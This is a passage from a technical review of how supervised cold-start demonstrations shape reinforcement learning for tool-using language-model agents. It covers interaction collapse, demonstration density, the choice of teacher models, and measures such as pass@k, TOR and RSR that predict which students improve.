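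Copying does cause problems at first. Cheng and colleagues describe an early checkpoint of their student that called a function by a name that didn't exist, got an error, imported the library again and repeated the same call. It kept doing this for more than 80 calls. It had learned to use the tool often and to retry after an error, but not to work out what was wrong.

The gain after RL also depends on how much the models may write. ASTER's tests had a default limit of 32,000 tokens, which can cut off a model that writes out long calculations. Cheng and colleagues allowed the original model 80,000 tokens, and it scored 82.5% on AIME without tools. ASTER reached 90.0% with a limit of 90,000. With these higher limits, ASTER's lead shrinks from about 12 points to 7.5 on AIME, and from about 25 to 8 on HMMT. Much of the agent's gain seems to come from using fewer tokens, because a few lines of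 code replace pages of arithmetic.

### Interaction collapse

Without a suitable cold start, RL can teach a model to mostly stop using tools. Zhang and colleagues call this interaction collapse. The model does nearly all its work in text and uses the tool, if at all, for a trivial check at the end.

Cheng and colleagues give an example of this way of working from an untrained 30-billion-parameter model. The problem asks how many different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads have no three neighbouring beads of the same colour. The model's reasoning produced 75.625, which cannot be a number of necklaces. The model then ran one piece of code that contained the same mistaken assumptions and rounded the result down, and answered 75. After training, it used code to count smaller cases along the way and got the correct answer, 88.

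A simple calculation shows how a reward for correct answers can cause the collapse. Suppose a student uses the tool in a share $q$ of its attempts. Those attempts succeed with probability $p_{\text{tool}}$ and the others with probability $p_{\text{text}}$, so the expected reward is

$$J = q\,p_{\text{tool}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{text}}$$

If a single adjustable number $\theta$ sets the share, with $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then RL follows the slope

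$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)\,(p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{text}})$$

ASTER's AIME scores give rough values of 0.55 for $p_{\text{tool}}$ and 0.73 for $p_{\text{text}}$. The slope is therefore negative, so RL reduces tool use before the student has had enough practice to use the tool well. The size of the slope depends on $q$. At 20% tool use it is −0.029, and at 98% it is −0.0035, about an eighth as large. A student that almost always uses the tool produces few text-only attempts for RL to reinforce, so it mostly learns to use the tool better. If $p_{\text{tool}}$ rises above $p_{\text{text}}$, the slope becomes positive and RL increases tool use. On this account, a cold start can lower the score and still help, because it commits the student to a method that needs practice to work well.

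The cold start can also make reasoning without tools less attractive. After Cheng and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter student only on demonstrations with tools, its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The habit of writing programs was so strong that the student kept doing it with no interpreter to run them, then made up the output and reasoned from it. In one attempt it repeated nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times. Mixing text-only solutions into the data brought the score back up to 49.0%.

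An agent can lose a tool habit without becoming less accurate. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent that had learned from demonstrations to crop parts of an image before answering questions about space and position. During RL, its use of the tool fell from around 20% to about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. If cropping didn't help the agent answer, RL removed a habit that wasn't worth keeping.

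In interaction collapse, the model stops making tool calls, though the calls themselves remain valid. Direct RL sometimes produces a different failure, in which the calls are garbled. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces the garbled calls to confusion among the special markers that open and close a call, and finds that the underlying ability largely survives. SFT on tool-use data before RL prevented the problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model still broke down occasionally, but reached a much higher score first.

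### Why the smallest dataset won

ASTER varies the number of tool calls in the demonstrations, which it calls interaction density. Copies of the 4-billion-parameter student were trained on different parts of a collection of 45,000 trajectories from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Every copy then went through the same RL. The number of updates in this table is calculated from the six passes and batches of 128 that the paper reports.

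| Demonstrations | Number | SFT updates | Rank on AIME after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine tool calls | 4,000 | About 190 | 1st |
| Full collection | 45,000 | About 2,100 | 2nd |
| At most five calls | 37,000 | About 1,700 | 3rd |
| At most one call | 22,000 | About 1,000 | 4th |

The students' ranking follows the share of tool-heavy trajectories in their SFT data, which is 100% for the winner, about 9% for the runner-up and zero for the other two. The winner had also copied the fewest examples, so less SFT might explain its win, but it doesn't explain the rest of the ranking, since the runner-up had the most SFT.

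The student that began from the tool-heavy demonstrations also kept the highest entropy throughout RL. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that it explored more widely and so found better solutions. That is plausible, but they did not vary the entropy with the demonstrations held fixed, so the high entropy might be a by-product of long exchanges with a tool rather than the reason for the better score.

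A trajectory with nine tool calls probably comes from a problem that suits computation, such as searching through many cases. Cheng and colleagues found that such problems make better demonstrations even at similar difficulty. They picked problems on which the teacher did much better with the tool than without it, and their student scored 75.0% on HMMT after SFT, compared with 69.6% with randomly chosen problems. The gain on BeyondAIME was only about a point. Some of ASTER's result may therefore come from the choice of problems rather than the number of calls.

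The students learned a method more than new answers. Zhang and colleagues ran the original 4-billion-parameter model eight times on the problems in their collection, and it solved 89% of them in at least six of the eight runs. Developers who choose only tasks that the student cannot do would have discarded nearly all of these problems.

The dense style has a cost when tool calls are scarce. The developers ran RL with a limit of either 50 or ten calls per attempt and tested both agents under different limits:

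| Calls allowed in the test | Trained with up to 50 | Trained with up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.3% | 51.5% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 77.7% |

Both agents had the same cold start. The one that could make more calls during RL learned to rely on them, and did much worse when it had only two.

### Complete recordings and stitched ones

Besides the number of tool calls, demonstrations differ in whether the solver had a tool while working. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared complete recordings of a teacher using a code interpreter with "stitched" ones. The stitched data came from ReTool, an earlier project that took plain-text solutions and replaced some calculations with code and its output. A stitched trajectory shows what a tool call looks like, but the original solver never had a tool, so it never decided when to use one, planned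 around it or recovered from an error message.

The researchers trained two students on each dataset and tested them right after SFT. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2025, with pass@32 in brackets where the paper reports it.

| Student | Untrained, no tool | Untrained, with tool | Stitched data | Complete data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 47.4% | 16.3% | 3.7% (22.2%) | 29.8% (72.9%) |
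| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% (25.6%) | 18.2% (48.4%) |

Training on the stitched data made the 4-billion-parameter student worse at using the tool. Training on the complete data nearly doubled its score with the tool, but that was still far below its earlier score without the tool. After RL it reached 70.0%, so this is another case where the score fell and then rose.

The two datasets also differ in other ways. The 3,000 complete trajectories came from a model specialised in code, a third were about programming problems, and a scoring model had picked the best attempts for two of the three problem sources. The 2,000 stitched trajectories were all about mathematics. The gaps in results are large enough that stitching probably matters, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference it explains.

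ASTER's developers used these same two datasets as the rival cold starts that did no better than direct RL. With the stitched data, the student's tool use rose and then dropped to a low level. With the complete data it settled at about four calls per attempt. The two teams were answering different questions under different conditions:

| | Yu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main student | Qwen3-4B Instruct, which has no built-in habit of long reasoning | Qwen3-4B Thinking, which reasons at length |
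| Comparison | Complete against stitched, after SFT | Each dataset against direct RL, after RL |
| Problems for RL | 30,000 in mathematics, science and code | 17,000 in mathematics |
| Reward | Correct answers, plus a limited bonus for tool calls | Correct answers only |
| Length limit in RL | About 16,000 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |

The main results are compatible, because a dataset can be much better than stitched data and still be no better than using no demonstrations. The results for the Thinking model do conflict. Yu and colleagues also tested this model, and with direct RL its tool calls fell to almost zero. With their complete demonstrations, it kept using the tool and ended up clearly better than without them. Zhang and colleagues started from the same model and the same published demonstrations and found no such benefit.

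The conditions during RL may explain this. A bonus for tool calls works against interaction collapse, and a limit of 16,000 tokens penalises a model that does everything in text. With twice that limit and no bonus, the Thinking model could do well without the tool, so direct RL was harder to beat. Neither team varied these conditions separately. Together, the two papers support the view that complete recordings teach tool use better than stitched ones, and that the final benefit depends on how well the student can already do without the tool.

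Yu and colleagues found that their strongest agents thought for longer and made fewer tool calls, of which more than 70% succeeded. This need not conflict with ASTER's advice on how often an agent should call its tools, because Yu and colleagues compared agents at the end of RL, whereas ASTER's advice concerns the demonstrations at the start. An agent can start with too many calls and learn to drop the useless ones. The ASTER agent made fewer calls as the first stage of RL went on, then more once the developers raised the length limit.

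Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the students' behaviour from 1 to 10 on planning, translating mathematics into code, recovering from errors, efficient use of tools and overall quality, regardless of whether the answer was right. All three cold starts scored higher than direct RL, and ASTER's scored highest. But under the rubric, an agent that reasons at length by hand instead of using the tool gets only 1 or 2 for efficiency, even if its method works. The two datasets that failed to improve accuracy still raised the judge's scores.

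### Which scores predict the result of RL

If the score after SFT is misleading, developers need another way to choose a starting point, since trying every candidate with RL takes a lot of compute. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports the largest study of this problem. The researchers trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and averaged their scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. The models wrote a single reply and used no tools.

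Two kinds of training data raised the score after SFT without a matching gain after RL. One was short examples, which the student learns quickly because they resemble what it already writes, but which contain little that is new. In one sample, the problem is to find how long an 18-metre train takes to cross a 36-metre bridge if it passes a pole in nine seconds. Another gives the chance of snow on 1 January as 1/20 and takes about 750 tokens to conclude that the chance on the next 1 January is also 1/20. The long samples run to about 8,000 tokens and contain much harder problems, so the comparison reflects difficulty as well as length.

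The other was repeated examples, which raise pass@1 but narrow what the student tries. On one test, a Llama student trained on varied examples scored 5 points lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but about 6 points higher after RL. Some repetition does help. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score after SFT kept improving for up to four passes over the examples, though its score after RL stopped improving after two.

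The researchers propose two better predictors. The first is the loss on held-out demonstrations. As a student starts to memorise its examples, the loss on those examples keeps falling but the loss on new ones rises. The second is pass@64, which they estimate from 256 attempts at each problem. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

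If the student solves a problem in five of 256 attempts, its score on that problem is 2% under pass@1 but 77% under pass@64. Pass@64 therefore gives more weight to the occasional successes that RL needs.

To test the predictors, the researchers ranked the students by each measure and compared the ranking with the one after RL, using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

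Here $d_i$ is the difference between a student's two ranks and $n$ is now the number of students. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| What varied in SFT | Student | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama, 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral, 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama, 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| | Mistral, 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

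A ranking with a correlation of 0.78 can still put the wrong student first. With ten students, swapping the best and the fifth best and leaving the others in order gives a correlation of 0.81. The lower rows have no held-out loss because each choice of examples needs its own held-out set, and losses on different sets are not comparable.

Each correlation rests on only 10 to 17 students, despite the hundreds of training runs. The researchers also left Qwen3 out of this test because different cold starts led to nearly the same result after RL. Most cold starts lowered Qwen3's final score compared with direct RL, though the longest examples raised it. Yu and colleagues' main agent and ASTER are both built on Qwen3, so the predictors are untested on the most relevant model family here.

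Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, gave 19 models different forms of SFT, followed by identical RL on logic puzzles. The rankings changed considerably after RL, and pass@k did not always predict the new order either. For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, the form of SFT with the best score before RL had the worst score afterwards.

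Their explanation is that a student spends effort copying steps that lead somewhere it would never go. A teacher may make an unusual move because it can carry it through. If the student copies the move but cannot follow it up, RL will find few successes there. The researchers' method, PEAR, therefore gives each token in the demonstration a weight that depends on how likely the student is to write what comes next:

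$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_\beta(y_j)}$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th of $T$ tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher, each probability depends on the text so far, and $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1. Suppose the teacher gave the next two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The product of the student-to-teacher ratios is about 0.03, so the student would hardly learn the move. In practice the method limits the effect of any one token, so it takes about 45 unlikely tokens to bring the weight down to 0.03.

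Four sizes of Qwen3 trained with this weighting scored 3 to 5 points higher on mathematics after RL than the same models given ordinary SFT before RL, although their scores before RL were not always higher. These students also write single replies, whereas a long task with tools gives a student many more chances to diverge from what the teacher did. That could make the weighting more useful or too noisy.

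### When a low score is just a low score

An agent can become strong without first getting worse. In Cheng and colleagues' best data test, the cold start raised their student's HMMT score with the tool from 58.3% to 82.5%. After RL, their agent reached 86.7% on HMMT and 96.7% on AIME 2025, ahead of the 77.1% and 90.0% that ASTER reached from the same original model. Cheng and colleagues used a different teacher, problems and RL method, so the comparison doesn't show which choice mattered.

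Cheng and colleagues also tested how long a 30-billion-parameter student should train on the demonstrations, starting separate RL runs after one, eight and 16 passes. After one pass, the student called tools often but badly, and RL reinforced its mistakes until training collapsed. The 16-pass version scored higher than the eight-pass version, but its training also collapsed. They suggest that it had begun to copy the teacher's quirks, such as the length of its answers. They now choose a starting point by pass@k and response length. *HaPRL* uses trial runs on 20 prompts for a similar purpose, measuring how often the agent answers, how often it selects a valid part of the image, how often it runs too long and how much it writes.

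Small models can lose accuracy in SFT and not recover it during RL, but a much larger dataset can reverse this. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports both results for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, trained on long written reasoning. With 128,000 examples, a student finished 13% above the version trained with RL alone, even where SFT had first lowered its score. ASTER's success with 4,000 examples therefore doesn't show that small datasets work in general. Overtraining on demonstrations isn't always harmful. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a student that had nearly memorised its demonstrations did about as well after RL as one that stopped earlier.

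Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check, but the same reversal appears in other kinds of task. It occurs in screen navigation, where the agent in *GUI Exploration Lab* did best after a single pass, and in search, with Jin and colleagues' student models. There is also some evidence that the habits carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter agent only on mathematics, but it scored 42.0% on a set of science problems and 55.6% on programming, compared with 27.5% and 51.4% for the original model. The original model had no tool in these tests, so part of the gain may come from the trained agent's access to an interpreter.

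## Does a stronger model make a better teacher?

Several comparisons have found that a stronger model is not always a better teacher, although developers often choose teachers by their benchmark scores. When Raoof and colleagues tried five teachers for software and command-line work, the strongest, GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the weakest student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which trains models to use new information in a document, reports a similar result. Its strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the CL-bench test, but Kimi-K3's student scored 19.7, the lowest of all the students. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, which scored 22.8.

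Such results don't show what went wrong, because two teachers' datasets can differ in many ways besides the teachers' strength. One teacher may have succeeded on easier tasks, written less reasoning or used an awkward format.

### Four teachers on the same tasks

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers on the same tasks. They turned Stack Overflow questions into 15,389 command-line tasks with automatic tests. The teachers attempted them using Terminus-2, a simple program that gives a model a single terminal and no other tools. For each teacher, they kept 8,100 successful trajectories on tasks that all four had solved. They then trained students with 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

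| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per trajectory | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude, the strongest problem-solver of the four teachers, produced the worst students, while DeepSeek, the weakest, produced the best. The ranking isn't fully reversed, though, since GLM-5 outscored Qwen3.5-Plus and also taught the larger student better. The differences between students are also small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, and DeepSeek's students solved four or five more than Claude's and one more than GLM-5's. All four teachers helped a great deal, as the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 3.4% before training.

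The design also removes a strong teacher's most obvious advantage, its ability to demonstrate tasks that weaker teachers fail. The experiment compares how teachers work on tasks they can all do, so it doesn't show which teacher would supply the best dataset if each contributed demonstrations of every task it could solve.

Claude may have been at a disadvantage as a teacher because Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks, including their files and reference solutions. The tasks may have been predictable to it, so it may have skipped steps that a student would need on unfamiliar tasks.

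The study has no RL stage. In Jin and colleagues' search experiment, the ranking of the datasets changed between SFT and the end of RL, and the same could happen here.

### Length and error messages

DeepSeek's trajectories were the longest and contained more mistakes to recover from, so either feature might explain its students' lead. To test length, Yang, Tao and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, and compared the shortest and longest successful attempts. The longest averaged 12.2 turns, 3.8 of them with errors, while the shortest averaged 8.9 turns, 2.7 of them with errors. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 12.7% after training on the longest attempts and 13.9% after training on the shortest.

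This seems to conflict with earlier evidence for long demonstrations. Raoof and colleagues got better students from trajectories with at least five turns, and *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on the longest quarter of its coding trajectories did much better than those trained on the shortest quarter. But those comparisons mixed tasks, and longer trajectories tend to come from harder ones. On the same task, a longer attempt may just be clumsier. However, the DeepSeek test covers only attempts of about nine to twelve turns, so Claude's average of 3.8 may still be too short to teach much.

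To test whether error recovery explained DeepSeek's lead, the researchers trained students on 1,700 tasks where none of the four teachers' trajectories contained an error message. DeepSeek's larger student scored 19.1%, only 1.5 points lower than with the full dataset. The other three teachers' students lost four to six points, and Claude's scored 10.5%. Error recovery therefore can't account for DeepSeek's lead.

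### Looking before acting

Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute the lead to how often DeepSeek inspected files and folders before changing them. They measure this with the Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR):

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \exists\, o \in \mathcal{O},\; o \prec a \;\text{and}\; \text{align}(o,a)\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions in a trajectory, such as writing a file or running a script, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, such as listing a folder or reading a file. $o \prec a$ means the observation came before the action, and $\text{align}(o,a)$ means both concern the same or a directly related file or folder. TOR is the share of actions that come after a relevant observation.

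In an invented example, an agent has to correct a sales figure and produce a new summary:

| Command | Type | Relevant look beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| List the folder `data` | Observation | – |
| Read `data/sales.csv` | Observation | – |
| Correct a line in `data/sales.csv` | Action | Yes |
| Run `report.py` | Action | No |
| Write `summary.txt` | Action | No |

One of the three actions counts, so TOR is 33%. If the agent had read `report.py` instead of listing the folder, TOR would be 67%.

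The teachers' ratios were 13.4% for DeepSeek, 7.3% for GLM-5, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 2.5% for Claude, and their 32-billion-parameter students' scores followed the same order. With four teachers, that could easily be a coincidence. The ratio also misses much of DeepSeek's checking, because a check after an action doesn't raise TOR unless another action on the same file follows. In 48% of its turns that combined observations and actions, DeepSeek looked only after acting, for example by reading a file it had just written. In 30%, it looked only before.

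The researchers then compared DeepSeek trajectories with high and low TOR on the same hard tasks. The larger student scored 14.6% after training on the high-TOR set and 11.8% after training on the low-TOR set, a gap of two or three tasks. The reported TORs are hard to reconcile, because the high-TOR set averaged 14.3% while the shortest attempts from the same pool of tasks averaged 15.5%. The researchers may have calculated the ratios or selected the trajectories differently.

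More direct evidence comes from an experiment that masked DeepSeek's observation-only turns in the loss. The students could still read what those turns revealed, but they weren't trained to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the smaller one's fell from 10.5% to 3.8%.

This also removed 40% of the turns the students learned from, so a second test masked fewer turns, with the same number masked in each of three conditions. The larger student scored 19.7% when the masked turns were observations unrelated to a later action, 19.1% when they were chosen at random, and 17.2% when they were observations that an action depended on. We would expect this order if looking before acting matters, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only two or three tasks.

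Changing Claude's instructions had a larger effect. The researchers told Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything, and collected new trajectories on the same 8,100 tasks. Its TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its larger student's score rose by about four points to 19.5%, level with GLM-5's. Claude's own success rate on the full set of tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%. Much of its weakness as a teacher therefore came from working habits that a short prompt could change.

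DeepSeek's failed trajectories were useful too, but only to the larger student. After training on 2,500 of them, the larger student scored 16.1%, slightly above the 15.5% it reached with 8,100 of Claude's successes. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 3.5%, only a point above its score before training. Yang, Tao and colleagues suggest that a more capable student can pick out a sound procedure from a failed attempt. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Jin and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter search agent also learned from failed attempts and then went through RL.

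### A small specialist against a large generalist

*Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares teachers in training that includes an RL stage. The agents answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, and the training aims to teach them to list sub-questions before their first search. One example question is which club the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or, a football award, played for in 2012. An agent without a plan put both parts into one query, retrieved pages about later awards and answered "Lionel Messi". An agent with a plan identified the winner, Kaká, and then looked up his club, Real Madrid.

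The researchers first tried to teach planning with direct RL. They concluded that it works only under three conditions:

- The model needs enough entropy at the start. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began at about 0.06 and stayed there. It wrote plans in the right format, but its later reasoning had little to do with them. Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which succeeded, began at about 0.5.
- Training has to remain stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did well for about 50 steps, then its entropy rose above 2.5, its output format broke down and the reward disappeared.
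- The model needs the skills that planning depends on. Qwen2.5-3B-Base learned to plan after it had learned to summarise the evidence from each search. When the researchers reversed the order, training collapsed.

A developer can measure the entropy before training and test for the missing skill, but the stability condition is little more than the claim that training works when it doesn't break down. The evidence for each condition also comes from comparing very few runs.

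Qian and colleagues then used the successful 3-billion-parameter model as a teacher, training other models on 4,500 of its trajectories before applying RL. For comparison, they used 4,500 correct trajectories from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model 24 times as large. The scores are the share of answers after RL that exactly match the key, averaged over seven question sets. The last two columns show the small teacher's lead in percentage points.

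| Student | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Lead on single-fact questions | Lead on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 41.4% | 43.0% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.1% | 46.1% | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 43.8% | 45.3% | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The small teacher's students did better in all three cases, but mostly on questions that need only one fact and hardly any planning. On multi-step questions, which the researchers designed the behaviour to handle, the two teachers' students did nearly equally well.

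The difference in stability is more striking. RL stayed stable after the small teacher's data, but after the 72-billion-parameter teacher's data it collapsed in several runs for both the 7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter students. For those runs, the table reports the best scores before the collapse. The large teacher's demonstrations still helped the 7-billion-parameter student, which reached 45.1% with them, compared with a peak of 40.5% under direct RL, which also collapsed.

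This comparison mixes the effect of the teacher's size with the effect of its training. The small teacher had already had 400 steps of RL, half on summarising evidence and half on planning, with the same search tool and much the same rewards as its students would later have. The 72-billion-parameter model had no such training. One of the three students also started from the same base model as the small teacher. To separate size from specialisation, the researchers would have to give the larger model the same RL before collecting its demonstrations.

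*IAPO* (2026) also suggests that a teacher's specialisation matters. It trains a small agent to use tools with images by having it match which parts of the input influence a teacher's output, rather than copy the teacher's text. A teacher trained with RL gave better results than a newer model used off the shelf. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) offers weaker evidence that a cold start doesn't need the strongest teacher. With GPT-4o-mini as the teacher instead of the larger GPT-4o, its 1.7-billion-parameter student still reached 51% on a guessing game after RL, against 17% for a rival method. The paper doesn't report the GPT-4o result on the same game alongside this one, so the effect of using the weaker teacher is unclear.

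### What a student can reproduce

Qian and colleagues blame the collapses on demonstrations that the student can't reliably reproduce. A small student is bad at imitating how the 72-billion-parameter model reasons and structures its output, which leaves RL with a poor starting point. *PIVOT* (2026) makes the same argument about successful attempts by strong teachers in general. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter coding agent got worse after copying a 27-billion-parameter model from a similar family. Its developers suspect a similar mismatch, although they had deliberately left the teacher's failures in the data.

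The terminal experiment seems to show the opposite. DeepSeek's trajectories produced the best students even though they were the hardest to imitate, with a final training loss of 0.183, compared with 0.063 to 0.070 for the other three teachers. Yang, Tao and colleagues argue that the high loss reflects habits the student didn't already have. Apparently, a demonstration can be unfamiliar either because it contains something worth learning or because it is too hard for the student to learn, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

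Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, propose a measure that might. For each token in a demonstration, they record its surprisal, which is $-\log p$ for a token to which the student gives probability $p$, and its rank in the student's list of possible next tokens. The Rank-Surprisal Ratio of a trajectory $x$ is

$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k}$$

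and a lower value means that the trajectory suits the student better. The cap of 100 prevents a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the sum. Three invented tokens show what the ratio favours:

| Teacher's token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student would write anyway | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| One the student would consider | 0.1 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.3 |
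| One the student would almost never write | 0.001 | 80 | 6.91 | 11.6 |

The best demonstrations under this measure are full of choices that the student wouldn't usually make but already ranks near the top.

The researchers tested the measure on mathematics problems with 11 teachers and five students, training every student on every teacher's solutions. Here are six of the teachers and two of the students, with average scores on four tests:

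| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 14B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 77.2% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 34.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 72.7% | 54.1% | 18.2% |

The 14-billion-parameter student did nearly as well with the strongest teacher as with any of the 11, whereas the 3-billion-parameter student did best with a mid-strength teacher. Across all 11 teachers, a teacher's own score correlated with its student's at 0.49 for the larger student and about zero (0.03) for the smaller one. The correlation between RSR and the students' scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value.

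Surprisal alone was a much poorer guide. Among a sample of six teachers, Magistral-Small's solutions were the least surprising to a 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-OSS-20B's were the most surprising. Qwen3-8B's fell in between, but they trained the best student of the three, which scored 52.0%, compared with 47.6% for Magistral-Small's and 42.7% for GPT-OSS-20B's. This suggests that methods such as GRAPE, which picks the correct solution to which the student assigns the highest probability, may choose examples that the student has little to learn from.

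RSR ranked the teachers about as well with a sample of 200 solutions per teacher as with the full 5,000. When the researchers used it to choose two of six teachers for each student, the students averaged 48.3%, compared with 45.7% for the two largest teachers and 48.7% for the best possible choices. However, the result depends on the cap, and lowering it from 100 to 50 reduced the average correlation to 0.70.

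All of this evidence comes from single-reply mathematics, using SFT without RL. RSR could explain why unfamiliar data helped in the terminal experiment but destabilised the search agents, if DeepSeek's inspection commands ranked high among its students' predictions and the 72-billion-parameter model's phrasing ranked low. This is a guess, because neither team reported these ranks.

### When the format gets in the way

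A strong model can also be a poor teacher even when its demonstrations succeed. In one of the *HYBRID-GYM* experiments, Xie and colleagues trained student models to find the code responsible for a reported bug and leave a comment there with a plan for fixing it. Training on successful trajectories from Claude and Qwen3-235B improved the student's performance on real software bugs, but training on successful trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini on the same tasks made it worse.

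The difference was that o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and made the tool call in the next, while the student needed to do both in a single turn. After training, the student produced turn after turn of reasoning and never called a tool. It had probably learned from the recordings that a reasoning-only turn was often the correct next thing to write. When it wrote one in use, it received no new information from a tool, so the situation still seemed to call for more reasoning.

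When the researchers joined each reasoning turn to the tool call that followed it and trained again, the same trajectories transferred well. The test used 50 relatively easy bugs, but the earlier failure was so complete that its cause is clearer than in most comparisons of teachers. Both versions of the data would have passed a check on the final answer.

The amount of reasoning in the demonstrations also matters. *SERA* (2026) found that GLM-4.5-Air was a much better teacher of coding agents than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two solved a similar share of software bugs themselves. SERA's developers thought GLM's longer, more detailed reasoning might partly explain the difference. When they removed the reasoning from 4,200 of GLM's trajectories and kept only the tool calls, the student did significantly worse. This could put some of the strongest closed models at a disadvantage as teachers,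 since their providers often withhold the full reasoning or release only a summary.

Habits that do no obvious harm also pass from teacher to student. In *WorkFactory* (2026), which trains agents for office work, GLM-5.3 used more turns and tool calls than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 30,000 tasks. GLM-5.3's student also used more of both than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's student on new tasks. Both students were far better than the original model.

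### Where the stronger teacher did better

The clearest evidence for a stronger teacher comes from comparing a model with earlier versions of itself. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) saved the attempts that a teacher made while learning mathematics or programming through RL. Students trained with plain SFT on these attempts did worse than students trained on new solutions from the finished teacher. The early attempts came from a model that hadn't yet learned some of the behaviour worth copying. But students trained on the saved attempts matched the finished teacher's students on average when the researchers started with the easiest problems, chose solutions to which the teacher had assigned high probability, and then trained on pairs of right and wrong answers.

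Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and the student trained by Kimi K2.5 scored higher on software repair (33.3%) than the one trained by GLM-4.7 (28.0%). Kimi K2.5 was also slightly better at software repair itself. *GLM-5* (2026) lists scores of 76.8% for Kimi K2.5 and 73.8% for GLM-4.7 on the full version of the same test.

A teacher can be too weak as well as too strong. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on its own attempts at mathematics problems, with a teacher scoring each token. The two weakest teachers brought quick early gains that soon levelled off. The second strongest, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with RL, worked best. The strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model also trained with RL, did worst and left the student at about 2% on AIME 2025. The researchers found that its scores encouraged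 the student's wrong attempts more than its right ones, apparently because the two models reasoned so differently. These teachers wrote no demonstrations, so the result applies to cold starts only by analogy.

A teacher's overall score may matter less than its ability to solve problems the student cannot. *SWE-growth* (2026) used a teacher that solved 192 of 688 software tasks, slightly fewer than the student's 195. Its developers built the training around problems that only the teacher could solve. After SFT and GRPO, the student solved 208 tasks, including 25 that neither model had solved before. The developers reported no run without the teacher for this comparison, so RL may account for much of the gain.

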